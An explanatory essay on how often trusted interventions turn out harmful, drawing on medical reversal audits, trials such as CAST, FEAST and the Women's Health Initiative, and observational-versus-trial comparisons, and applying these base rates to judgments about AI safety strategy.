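# Base rates of sign reversal in medicine, development aid and social policy

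## What a sign reversal is and how its rate is measured

A sign reversal occurs when an intervention that experts trusted to improve an outcome makes it worse. The rate of sign reversal is the share of such trusted interventions that do harm. The best evidence on this rate comes from medicine, social policy and development aid, where researchers have occasionally tested interventions that professionals already believed in. One well-known example is Scared Straight, an American programme that took young people into prisons to frighten them out of crime, but increased offending in randomized trials. People who work on the risks of advanced AI also need to know how often trusted interventions do harm, but they can rarely test their own.

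The *sign* of an effect is whether the intervention makes the outcome better or worse than it would have been otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative outcome, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose burglaries in a town fall by 5% in the year after the police start a new kind of patrol. If they would have fallen by 10% without the patrols, the patrols did harm.

The sign of an effect also depends on what the treatment is compared with. Medical Xpress (2013), in *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits*, reported that hormone therapy after the menopause, which doctors had hoped would protect the heart, did worse than no intervention. It also reported that routine use of the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors thread through the heart to monitor patients in shock, did worse than less invasive ways of managing the patient. A patient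 with a catheter may still be far better off than one who receives no care at all.

### Harm, no benefit, and less benefit than believed

Two uses of the stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open, show the difference between a reversal to harm and a reversal to no benefit. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) describes both. The reversal to harm involved a stent for the arteries of the brain, which the US Food and Drug Administration allowed in 2005 based on one study without a control group. That study suggested that the device could widen the artery. In the only randomized study of the device, in 2011, 14.7% of the patients who received the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medical treatment. The reversal to no benefit involved stents in the heart.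 A 2007 trial named COURAGE found that for patients with stable angina (chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion), routine stenting was no better than starting with medical treatment.

Medical researchers use the term *medical reversal* for both ineffective and harmful practices. A reversal occurs when an established practice turns out to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (2015) describes it as the discovery that a practice is "ineffective or harmful". Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, distinguish it from replacement, in which a good treatment gives way to a better one.

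Some interventions help, but less than people believed. If doctors expect a drug to prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 patients and it prevents 2, they were wrong about the size of the effect but not its sign. The smaller benefit may be reason enough to stop paying for the drug, but this is not a reversal of either kind.

### The vocabulary of trials

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it. In a *randomized trial* they assign people or places to an intervention by chance, and those who do not get it form the *control group*. Chance assignment averages out the other differences between the groups, so the control group's results estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the intervention. In an *observational study* researchers compare people who did and did not receive the intervention, without having assigned it. People who take vitamins may also smoke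 less, and researchers may then attribute the benefits of smoking less to the vitamins. Statisticians can adjust for smoking if someone recorded it, but they cannot do the same for a difference that nobody measured.

When an outcome either happens or doesn't, researchers often report an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the brain stent study, the odds of stroke or death were 14.7 to 85.3 (about 0.17) with the stent and 5.8 to 94.2 (about 0.06) without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.8. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the stent protected patients. For a good outcome, such as recovery, a ratio below 1 would instead mean harm. The odds ratio here is a little larger than the ratio of the risks (about 2.5), and the gap widens as events become more common.

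Some of any such difference may be due to chance. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the *p-value* as the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the hypothesis under test. That hypothesis is usually that the effect is zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is 0.05 or less. A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that would have a p-value above 0.05 if tested on the same data. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true effect.

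Neither number is the probability that an intervention works, though trained people often read them that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) is a *systematic review* of this problem, meaning a search for all the studies on a question with explicit rules about which to include. Two people independently screened each of 6,300 references from four databases, and the review included 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants in total. Misreadings were widespread in every group, including people who teach statistics.

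Taking "not significant" to mean "no effect" is the most damaging misreading when counting reversals. For example, a trial of a treatment meant to prevent deaths might give an odds ratio of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.20. The result is not significant, but the data are compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and a real harm. Greenland and colleagues stress that zero effect is only one of many values that such data fail to exclude. So some of the practices that researchers classify as "no benefit" will help a little, and others will do a little harm.

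A significant estimate can also point in the opposite direction from the true effect (a type S error, or *sign error*) or have the wrong magnitude (a type M error), as Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations*. How often either happens depends on a study's power, the probability that a study of that design will give a significant result for a true effect of a given size. At 80% power, roughly one significant result in a million has the wrong sign, and significant estimates overstate the true effect by about 12% on average.

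At the other extreme, Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than the others to have a girl as their first child. Based on the wider literature on sex ratios, they expected a true difference well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a study of that size would produce a significant result in the right direction 4.9% of the time and in the wrong direction 1.1% of the time. Its significant results would exaggerate the size of the effect eightfold on average, and nearly a fifth of them would have the wrong sign.

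In Gelman and Carlin's calculations, exaggeration becomes a problem once power drops below 50%, and sign errors only once it drops below 10%. If experts based their confidence on small, noisy studies, we should therefore expect many exaggerated benefits and fewer reversals to harm. But Gelman and Carlin assume unbiased estimates, and an observational study that compares dissimilar groups can get the sign wrong no matter how many people it includes.

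### Numerators and denominators

A *base rate* is the share of cases in a defined group that have a given feature, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The group is called the *reference class*. A hospital assessing whether an old back operation helps patients could start from the reversal rate among all medical practices, among surgical procedures, or among operations for back pain. The operation belongs to all three classes, their rates probably differ, and no statistical rule determines which one to use.

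The numerator of the rate depends on what counts as a reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) lists 396 medical reversals. It counts a result as negative if, for example, the practice failed to show statistical superiority over a lesser standard on an outcome such as mortality. A practice that killed patients and a practice that did nothing for them would both qualify. Calculating a rate of harm from such a list therefore requires going back to the trials and separating the harmful practices from the ineffective ones.

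The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed ten years of one journal and found 1,344 articles about a medical practice. Of these, 363 tested an established practice, and 146 of those (40%) contradicted it. Prasad and Ioannidis divided the same 146 by all 1,344 articles and got 11%. Both figures are correct, but in a statement carried by Medical Xpress, Prasad described the 40% as a share of "current medical practice", which covers everything doctors do and which nobody had counted.

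A count of practices also gives each practice the same weight. Prasad and Ioannidis report that only a few hundred Americans received the brain stent, because the public insurer Medicare would pay for it only inside a randomized trial, whereas millions of patients received stents for stable angina. Each counts as one reversal, although a count of patients would give the angina stents far more weight.

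The measured rate of reversal also depends on how researchers choose what to test. Prasad and Ioannidis advise them to give priority to practices that rest on the weakest evidence, cost the most or have well-documented harms, and to fields where doctors would accept an unfavourable result. To the extent that researchers do this, weak evidence and known harms should make the tested practices worse on average than the untested ones. Favouring fields with receptive doctors could have the opposite effect, because practices that doctors strongly defend would go untested. Untested practices may also lack good evidence. Prasad and Ioannidis cite a survey of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions, and Ioannidis told Ipaktchian (2012) that many practices which later failed had entered medicine long ago with little or no evidence.

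### A thousand trusted practices

Suppose doctors trust 1,000 practices, and researchers test 100 of them in trials large enough to make chance error negligible. They find that 10 are harmful, 30 are useless and 60 are helpful. The following rates are then all correct.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals to harm among tested practices | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Reversals of either kind among tested practices | 40 of 100 | 40% |
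| Harmful practices among the reversals | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Harmful practices among tested practices that had any effect | 10 of 70 | 14% |
| Practices known to be harmful among all trusted practices | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Practices known to be harmful or useless among all trusted practices | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

Someone could quote the 40% to alarm people or the 1% to calm them. The 1% is probably the worse guide, because calculating it means counting 900 untested practices as if they had passed.

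None of these is necessarily the rate for the untested 900. The trial results alone are compatible with anywhere from none to all of them being harmful. To narrow that range, we need to know how the researchers chose the 100 they tested. If they chose at random, 10% is a fair estimate for the rest, or about 90 harmful practices, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. If they chose practices that already looked doubtful, the rest are probably better, and a rate of 2%, for example, would mean 18 harmful ones. If they avoided practices with powerful defenders, the rest could be worse, and a rate of 20% would mean 180.

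Harris and Buchbinder, in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, cite an estimate that around 30% of medical care is ineffective and another 10% is harmful. These figures match the invented ones by coincidence. They are shares of all medical care, which may differ from the shares of tested practices that are ineffective or harmful.

### AI strategy judgments

An *AI strategy judgment* is a claim that some action, such as a policy, a research programme or a campaign, will make the outcome of advanced AI better. Examples are that more research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, lowers the risk of catastrophe; that governments should keep the number of leading AI companies small; and that people who worry about AI should refuse to help build it. These claims all sound reasonable, but someone has described how each action could backfire.

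In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described several ways that efforts to make AI safer could backfire. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment research might draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or give them a false sense of security. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow a little, which he would welcome, but that the field would be left to people who care less about the risks. He thinks the net effect would be bad. He is not a disinterested judge of that question, because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who is its president.

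*Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, a collection of quotations, includes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's view that having only a few AI companies makes regulation and coordination easier but leaves a very powerful technology in very few hands. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that work on safety problems that executives and officials can easily see may have negative value, because these people hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem in it. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Dai also gives a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving the visible problems first is sometimes necessary to learn how to solve the others.

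In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn one's conclusion about where to direct one's efforts. Someone who misses one can reason carefully and still work against their own goal. So far, people can only guess how likely this is in AI. In Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, estimated that some kinds of safety work, if they matter at all, have about 60 to 40 odds of having helped rather than hurt when judged 20 to 50 years later. For effects on the very long-run future, Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49. Neither had a set of past cases to count. Nobody has tested a hundred AI strategy judgments and sorted them into harmful, useless and helpful, so anyone who wants a base rate has to borrow it from a field where researchers have done this.

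## Audits of established medical practices

Medicine comes closest to having such a count. Several teams have gone through years of journal articles, picked out the studies that tested a practice doctors already used, and recorded how many of those practices failed. The American oncologist Vinay Prasad and his colleagues published the two best-known audits in 2013 and 2019.

### How the two main audits worked

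For *A decade of reversal*, Prasad's team examined all 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010 and excluded 700 that did not concern a medical practice, which left 1,344. According to the methods section, as quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors, two reviewers read each of these in full and decided whether the practice was new or already in use and whether the result was positive. The two reviewers had to discuss fewer than 3% of the articles, and a third reviewer settled fewer than 1%.

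The reviewers then placed each conclusive article in one of four categories. Two were replacement and reversal. The third was *reaffirmation*, in which an existing practice beats a lesser standard, such as a placebo or an older, simpler treatment. The fourth was "back to the drawing board", in which a new practice fails to beat the current standard of care.

| | Better than the comparison | No better | Inconclusive | Total |
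|---|---|---|---|---|
| New practices | 756 (replacement) | 165 (back to the drawing board) | 60 | 981 |
| Existing practices | 138 (reaffirmation) | 146 (reversal) | 79 | 363 |

Only 27% of the articles (363) tested an existing practice. Of these, 40% reversed the practice, 38% reaffirmed it and 22% were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive articles, 51% were reversals.

The paper's abstract defines a reversal as a practice "no better than" a lesser therapy, but the definition in its methods section is "inferior to", which would mean that every reversed practice did harm. The paper's examples fit the abstract's definition. In one, a 2003 study, high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant did not improve survival in advanced breast cancer. The 146 reversed practices therefore did no better than something simpler, and an unknown number of them did harm. About a quarter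 of the reversals came from studies that were not randomized trials.

The 2019 audit, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, used only randomized trials. Herrera-Perez and colleagues, with Prasad as senior author, started from 7,036 articles in JAMA and the Lancet (2003 to 2017) and the New England Journal (2011 to 2017). They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice and removed 1,373 that tested novel practices (those that doctors used only within trials). That left 1,644 trials of established practices. Of these, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 were tentative reversals. The team then looked for a systematic review of the randomized evidence on each tentative reversal. Reviews refuted 19 of the reversals, which left 396.

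The team counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or if the practice failed to beat a lesser standard on an outcome such as death. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to do better. So an expensive treatment that works as well as a cheap one would count as a reversal, even if both help patients a great deal.

The 396 reversals are 6% of the 7,036 articles, 13% of the 3,017 trials and 24% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. The paper gives the first two percentages, but the third is the right comparison for the 40% from 2013.

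The gap between 24% and 40% comes mostly from the denominator, the number of studies classed as tests of existing practices. Reversals made up similar shares of all studies of medical practices, new and old, in the two audits (11% in 2013 and 13% in 2019). But Prasad's team classed 27% of the studies in the first audit as tests of existing practices, while the 2019 team classed 54% that way. The 2019 team counted a practice as existing if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show doctors using it outside a trial, and they included unapproved uses of approved drugs and practices found only outside the United States. This broad definition probably explains much of the larger denominator.

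An audit of the New England Journal alone should give a higher rate, because reversals made up 8.6% of its articles in the 2019 audit, compared with 5.3% of JAMA's and 4.3% of the Lancet's. Adding back the 19 refuted cases would raise the rate only from 24% to 25%.

### Two further audits

*Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017), a master's thesis at Western University in Canada, audited the New England Journal again for 2000 to 2016. Of 611 randomized trials that tested an established practice, 54% were reversals. The thesis describes a reversal as a practice that turns out to be worse than people originally believed, which could include practices that still help, but less than doctors thought.

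The lowest rate comes from cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method as the 2019 audit to three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. It found 1,542 randomized trials, of which 495 tested established practices. Sixty-eight of these were tentative reversals, but later reviews refuted four, leaving 64, or 13% of the 495. Doctors had been using the reversed practices for a median of at least nine years, and one practice for 50.

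| Audit | Journals and years | Trials or studies of established practices | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues (2013) | New England Journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Qureshi | New England Journal, 2000–2016 | 611 | about 330 | 54% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) | JAMA and Lancet, 2003–2017; New England Journal, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

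Haslam and colleagues found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, or 4%. This rate doesn't support their suggestion that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, because two-thirds of the trials tested new practices, and practices that nobody tested aren't counted.

These four audits are not independent. Prasad worked on three of them, and Qureshi's audit shares trials with both general audits. The range from 13% to 54% mostly reflects which journals the reviewers read and what they counted as established practice.

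### How many of the reversals were to harm

None of these rates measures how often an established practice was harmful. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* includes a table summarising 20 of the 396 trials with their main results. We can estimate a rate of harm by sorting these 20 trials by how patients fared under the established practice.

In four of the 20, patients did significantly worse on an important outcome:

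- People with an inflammation inside the eye who received a steroid implant had worse vision after seven years than people who took drugs for the whole body.
- People on a weight-loss programme who also wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kg in two years, whereas those without one lost 5.9 kg.
- When ambulance crews used an automatic device for chest compressions, 3.1% of patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% when the crews pressed by hand.
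- Heart bypass operations on a beating heart led to 28% more deaths within five years than operations with a heart-lung machine.

In three more trials, the practice brought no benefit on the main outcome and caused more complications. For example, compression stockings did not prevent blood clots in the legs of stroke patients, and 5% of the patients who wore them had adverse events such as skin damage, compared with 1% of the others. The other two trials tested the pulmonary artery catheter in heart failure and immediate delivery for women whose waters broke a few weeks early. One trial, of hormone therapy after the menopause, found both harms and benefits. The remaining 12 found no significant difference.

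On a strict count, 4 of the 20 reversals (20%) involved practices found to be harmful. The count rises to 7 (35%) if we include practices that had no benefit and caused extra complications. If these shares held for all 396 reversals, roughly 80 to 140 practices would be harmful, or 5% to 8% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. With the 40% reversal rate from 2013, the range would be 8% to 14%.

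This estimate is rough. The team chose the 20 to represent different kinds of practice and fields of medicine, so those 20 may not be typical. Even with a random sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval around the strict 20% would run from about 6% to 44%. Sorting all 396 summaries in the paper's supplementary file the same way would give a much more reliable figure.

The 12 trials without a significant difference may also have missed real effects in both directions. In Ghana, 24.5 of every 1,000 newborns who received vitamin A died in infancy, compared with 21.8 of every 1,000 who received a placebo. The confidence interval runs from 5% fewer deaths to 33% more. In a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, the screened women had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. Both practices are on the list of reversals, although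 the best estimate is a small harm for vitamin A and a worthwhile benefit for mammograms.

Each entry in the table is a trial rather than a distinct practice, so beating-heart bypass surgery appears twice. One trial found harm, and the other found almost identical results with and without the heart-lung machine. A later analysis of eight pooled trials found more long-term deaths after beating-heart surgery, which supports the trial that found harm.

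Any such count may also be too low. One of the paper's peer reviewers, whose comments the journal published with the article, objected that randomized trials measure harms poorly, especially harms that appear long after treatment. A trial can therefore find "no difference" for a practice that harms patients after follow-up ends.

### Two trials that found more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is one of the clearest cases of a reversal to harm. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The number of extra beats is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, here survival.

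The CAST investigators first gave patients the drugs and then randomized those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the treatment appeared to work for everyone in the comparison. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Most of the additional deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

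These figures also help explain why experienced doctors had not noticed the harm. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. A cardiologist with 21 such patients would see perhaps two deaths in ten months instead of one, among people already at risk of dying, and would see the extra beats disappear from nearly every patient's recordings.

Prasad's *The reversal of cardiology practices* groups CAST with the stent trial COURAGE as studies that overturned a practice by showing no survival benefit. Neither treatment improved survival, but the one tested in CAST more than doubled the death rate, while stents made no difference to it.

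The second trial tested fluid boluses, large amounts of fluid that doctors run quickly into a vein to treat shock, a condition in which too little blood reaches the organs. Boluses were standard emergency care for children in rich countries, and international guidelines recommended them for children in shock. The FEAST trial, reported in *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection* (Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues, 2011), randomized 3,141 children with a severe feverish illness and signs of poor circulation at six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. One group received a bolus of salt solution, another a bolus of albumin (a blood protein) in solution, and the third no bolus. All three groups received ordinary slow fluids and other care.

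Within 48 hours, 10.5% of the children in the two bolus groups had died, compared with 7.3% of those without a bolus, or about one extra death for every 31 children treated. As in CAST, the treatment had improved the signs that doctors watch. Shock resolved within the first hour more often in the children who received a bolus.

The FEAST result may not apply everywhere. The hospitals had no intensive care, so doctors could not put a child on a ventilator if the extra fluid caused breathing trouble. Many of the children had malaria or severe anaemia, and the trial excluded children with gastroenteritis, who need fluid because they have lost it. *Effect heterogeneity*, real variation in an effect from one place or population to another, could therefore change the sign of the result. The trial gives strong evidence that boluses killed children in hospitals like these, but much weaker evidence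 about their effect in a well-equipped hospital in London.

### Which practices researchers test and journals publish

Doubtful practices are probably tested in trials more often than trusted ones, because doctors and ethics committees rarely agree to randomize patients unless they are unsure which option is better. This would make the audits overstate the rate of reversal in medicine.

The 2013 figures fit this explanation. New practices beat their comparison in 77% of the articles that tested them, but existing practices did so in only 38%, even though new practices were compared with the current standard of care and existing ones with something lesser. If researchers had picked existing practices at random, we would expect more than 38% to beat the weaker comparison.

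Selective submission and publication could produce the same pattern. Science-Based Medicine suggests that researchers are most likely to send a study to the New England Journal when it shows that a new therapy works or that a common one fails. A contribution to *how to think about medical reversals* (2019), a statistics blog discussion, adds that journals usually prefer positive results, but that once a leading journal has published a positive study, a negative one on the same question becomes more important to publish. The lower rate in the cancer journals is consistent with general journals favouring surprising results, although cancer medicine may just differ from other fields.

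Other evidence suggests that publication bias hides reversals. A peer reviewer of the 2019 audit thought so, and asked why the team had left out the BMJ, a British journal with a record of publishing such work. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials go unreported. They also note that their list omits olaratumab, a drug for a rare group of cancers called sarcomas. US regulators approved it in 2016 after a small randomized trial, and thousands of patients took it before a larger trial found no gain in survival. The drug was left off the list because the larger trial's full results had not appeared in a journal. Reversals may be overrepresented in leading journals and still underreported in the literature as a whole.

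In their published reply to the reviewers, Herrera-Perez and colleagues said that they had agreed on the three journals with their funder in advance, and that the project had already taken 7,000 hours of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars. The reviewers also asked whether the definition of a reversal was too permissive, since some of the practices might never have been recommended or widely used. The team called this a fair point and said that use of the listed practices ranges from occasional to nearly universal, but that measuring it would have required searching administrative records for every practice.

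The audits mix contested practices with ones that nearly every specialist endorsed, and they don't report separate rates for the two. This seriously limits their use for estimating how often *confident* recommendations fail. In the vitamin A entry, for example, one expert group supported giving the vitamin to young infants, but the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence to recommend it.

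Some of the reversals might not survive further research. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 (53%) and were inconclusive on 109, while the other 78 had no systematic review. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the rate from 24% to 13% of trials of established practices. This is probably too strict, because it counts every practice without a conclusive review as not reversed. Reviews that reached a conclusion confirmed 209 reversals and refuted 19, which is 92% agreement. That figure is somewhat inflated, since a confirming review had to include the trial in question, and a large trial can decide the result of a review by itself. The team did not formally assess the quality of the reviews, but told the referees that 70% of the confirmations came from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews.

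In a press release about the 2013 audit, carried by 3BL Media, Prasad said that the 146 practices "never worked". He also said that the findings only called the practices into question and were not the final word on any of them. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, because a single trial can miss a real benefit, and a practice can stop helping when other care improves.

Ioannidis wrote an editorial to accompany the audit, *How Many Contemporary Medical Practices Are Worse Than Doing Nothing or Doing Less?* In the passages quoted in the same press release, he calls the 146 reversals success stories of a kind, because they can encourage doctors to question what they do and to do less. He asks whether guidelines should require stronger evidence before recommending a practice, and argues that careful trials of expensive practices would be excellent investments.

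### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Some practices do not fit an audit's categories because good trials disagree. Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and reduce the force of its beat, are a current example. Trials from the 1980s and earlier showed that they prevented deaths after a heart attack, and doctors have prescribed them routinely ever since. But those trials took place before doctors commonly reopened blocked arteries with stents and prescribed statins, so patients today may have less to gain.

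Four large trials in 2024 and 2025 retested the practice, mostly in patients whose hearts still pumped fairly well. Doctors measure this by the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. In a healthy heart, it is more than half.

In REDUCE-AMI, Yndigegn and colleagues (2024) followed 5,020 heart attack patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. Over about three and a half years, 7.9% of those assigned to beta-blockers died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those not assigned to them. The difference was not significant, so an auditor would record a reversal. In ABYSS, Silvain and colleagues (2024) assigned 3,698 patients who had been stable on beta-blockers for at least six months to stop or continue. Of those who stopped, 23.8% died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalised for heart or circulation problems,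 compared with 21.1% of those who continued. Hospital stays accounted for most of the difference. The investigators could not show that stopping was as safe as continuing, which counts in favour of the established practice.

The two trials from 2025 also had conflicting results. In REBOOT, Ibanez and colleagues randomized about 8,500 patients in Spain and Italy and found no benefit from beta-blockers, with slightly more deaths, heart attacks and admissions for heart failure among those taking them. In BETAMI–DANBLOCK, Munkhaugen and colleagues randomized 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark and found that beta-blockers helped. Of the patients taking them, 14.2% died or had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of the others. The main difference was in new heart attacks, while deaths were about equal.

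An audit that included all four trials would have two results against the practice and two in its favour. The results may differ partly because the trials enrolled different patients. When researchers pooled the data from these and similar trials in 2025, they found no clear benefit for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or more, but about a 25% lower risk of death, heart attack or heart failure for those between 40% and 49%. The second result is based on fewer than 2,000 patients. If it is confirmed, beta-blockers will count as a reversal to no benefit for most of the people who now take them after a heart attack and as a reaffirmed treatment for the rest.

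## Observational findings later tested in randomized trials

Doctors often trust a treatment because people who use it live longer than people who don't. A later randomized trial can show whether that observational evidence pointed in the right direction. In the best-known collection of such tests, trials confirmed none of 52 observational claims. However, a large review found that observational studies and randomized trials agree closely on average.

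### How confounding can reverse a sign

*Confounding* occurs when people who receive an intervention differ from those who don't in some other way that also affects the outcome. For example, a pill might raise everyone's risk of death by a quarter, but people whose risk is already low might be more likely to take it.

| | Takes the pill | Doesn't take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people | 200 deaths among 8,000 (2.5%) | 80 deaths among 4,000 (2.0%) |
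| High-risk people | 250 deaths among 2,000 (12.5%) | 600 deaths among 6,000 (10.0%) |
| Everyone | 450 deaths among 10,000 (4.5%) | 680 deaths among 10,000 (6.8%) |

The pill does harm in both groups, but people who take it die a third less often overall than people who don't, because most of them were at low risk to begin with.

If researchers know which people have a low risk, they can compare pill-takers with non-takers at the same risk and see the harm. But if their questionnaire put one person in five in the wrong group, pill-takers would appear to die 26% less often among people recorded as low-risk and 15% less often among those recorded as high-risk. The estimated effect would have the wrong sign even though the researchers had adjusted for the right factor, a problem statisticians call *residual confounding*.

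Observational data can suggest a wrong causal conclusion even when the association is large and rises with the dose. In pooled data on more than 390,000 middle-aged men, the suicide rate was 43% higher among light smokers than among non-smokers, 88% higher among moderate smokers and more than twice as high among heavy smokers. This is probably because the mental and social conditions that lead to suicide also lead people to smoke, not because smoking causes suicide.

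Beta-carotene, a nutrient in carrots and other vegetables, had a more plausible mechanism, because it limits a kind of chemical damage linked to heart disease and cancer. In pooled observational studies, people with a high intake had 31% fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease (confidence interval 20% to 41% fewer). In pooled randomized trials, supplements increased these deaths by 12% (confidence interval 4% to 22%). Neither interval includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

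### Young and Karr's 52 claims

Young and Karr (2011) found 12 papers reporting randomized trials of 52 claims from observational studies. The trials confirmed none of the claims in the direction the observational studies had indicated. For five claims, the trial found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

The trials confirmed none of the 52 claims, but the effect reversed to harm in 5 of them, or about 10%. For the other 47, the trials found no significant effect either way, which doesn't rule out small benefits or harms.

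If the treatments had no effect on any of the 52 claimed outcomes, we would expect one or two significant results in the wrong direction by chance. There were five, so some of the harms are probably real. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 10% reversal rate would run from about 3% to 21%. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the claims were tested in the same trial on the same participants, such as those about vitamin D and calcium separately and together, and because the reversals involve only a few treatments, mainly hormone therapy and beta-carotene.

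Young and Karr compiled their list without the explicit search rules of a systematic review, and it is not a random sample of observational claims. As with the audits of medical practices, researchers probably tested the more doubtful claims, and a trial that overturns a famous claim is easier to find than a trial that confirms an obscure one. Most of the claims on the list concern vitamins, diets or hormones that healthy people use to prevent disease. People who choose these tend to look after themselves in other ways, which makes confounding especially likely.

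Young and Miller (2014), in *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?*, attribute much of the failure of observational findings to flexible analysis. A researcher who has recorded ten characteristics of each participant can adjust for any combination of them, which gives 1,024 possible analyses, and readers usually see only a few. Young and Miller also cite Ioannidis's study of highly cited medical research, which found that later research confirmed 19 of 28 claims from randomized trials but only 1 of 6 from observational studies. Five of the six observational studies reported p-values, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.015. Values this low are good evidence against chance, but confounding can produce them as easily as a real effect can.

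### Hormone therapy after the menopause

Hormone therapy replaces the estrogen that a woman's body stops making at menopause. By the 1990s many doctors prescribed it to prevent heart disease as well as relieve hot flushes. The main evidence came from observational research such as the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades. In 2000, Grodstein and colleagues reported that nurses who were taking hormones had 39% less coronary heart disease than those who had never taken them, after adjustment for smoking, weight and other risk factors.

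The Women's Health Initiative tested this in two randomized trials of American women aged 50 to 79. In one, 16,608 women received either a placebo or estrogen with a progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining of the womb from cancer. The investigators stopped that trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. In the other, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy received either estrogen alone or a placebo. This trial ended in 2004. The table gives *hazard ratios*, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. As with odds ratios, a figure above 1 means more events with treatment. The dementia results come from a substudy of women aged 65 and over.

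| Outcome | Earlier observational studies | Estrogen with progestin | Estrogen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | Lower risk | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 0.91 (0.75–1.12) |
| Probable dementia | Lower risk | 2.05 (1.21–3.48) | 1.49 (0.83–2.66) |
| Stroke | No clear effect | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 1.39 (1.10–1.77) |
| Breast cancer | Higher risk | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 0.77 (0.59–1.01) |
| Blood clots in the lungs | Higher risk | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 1.34 (0.87–2.06) |
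| Hip fracture | Lower risk | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 0.61 (0.41–0.91) |
| Colorectal cancer | Lower risk | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 1.08 (0.75–1.55) |

For the combined treatment, the effects on heart disease and dementia changed sign between the observational studies and the trial, while those on breast cancer, blood clots, hip fractures and colorectal cancer kept the same direction. Estrogen alone did not give the expected protection against heart disease, a reversal to no benefit. Women on estrogen alone also had fewer cases of breast cancer than those on placebo, which may be a reversal in their favour, but the result fell just short of significance.

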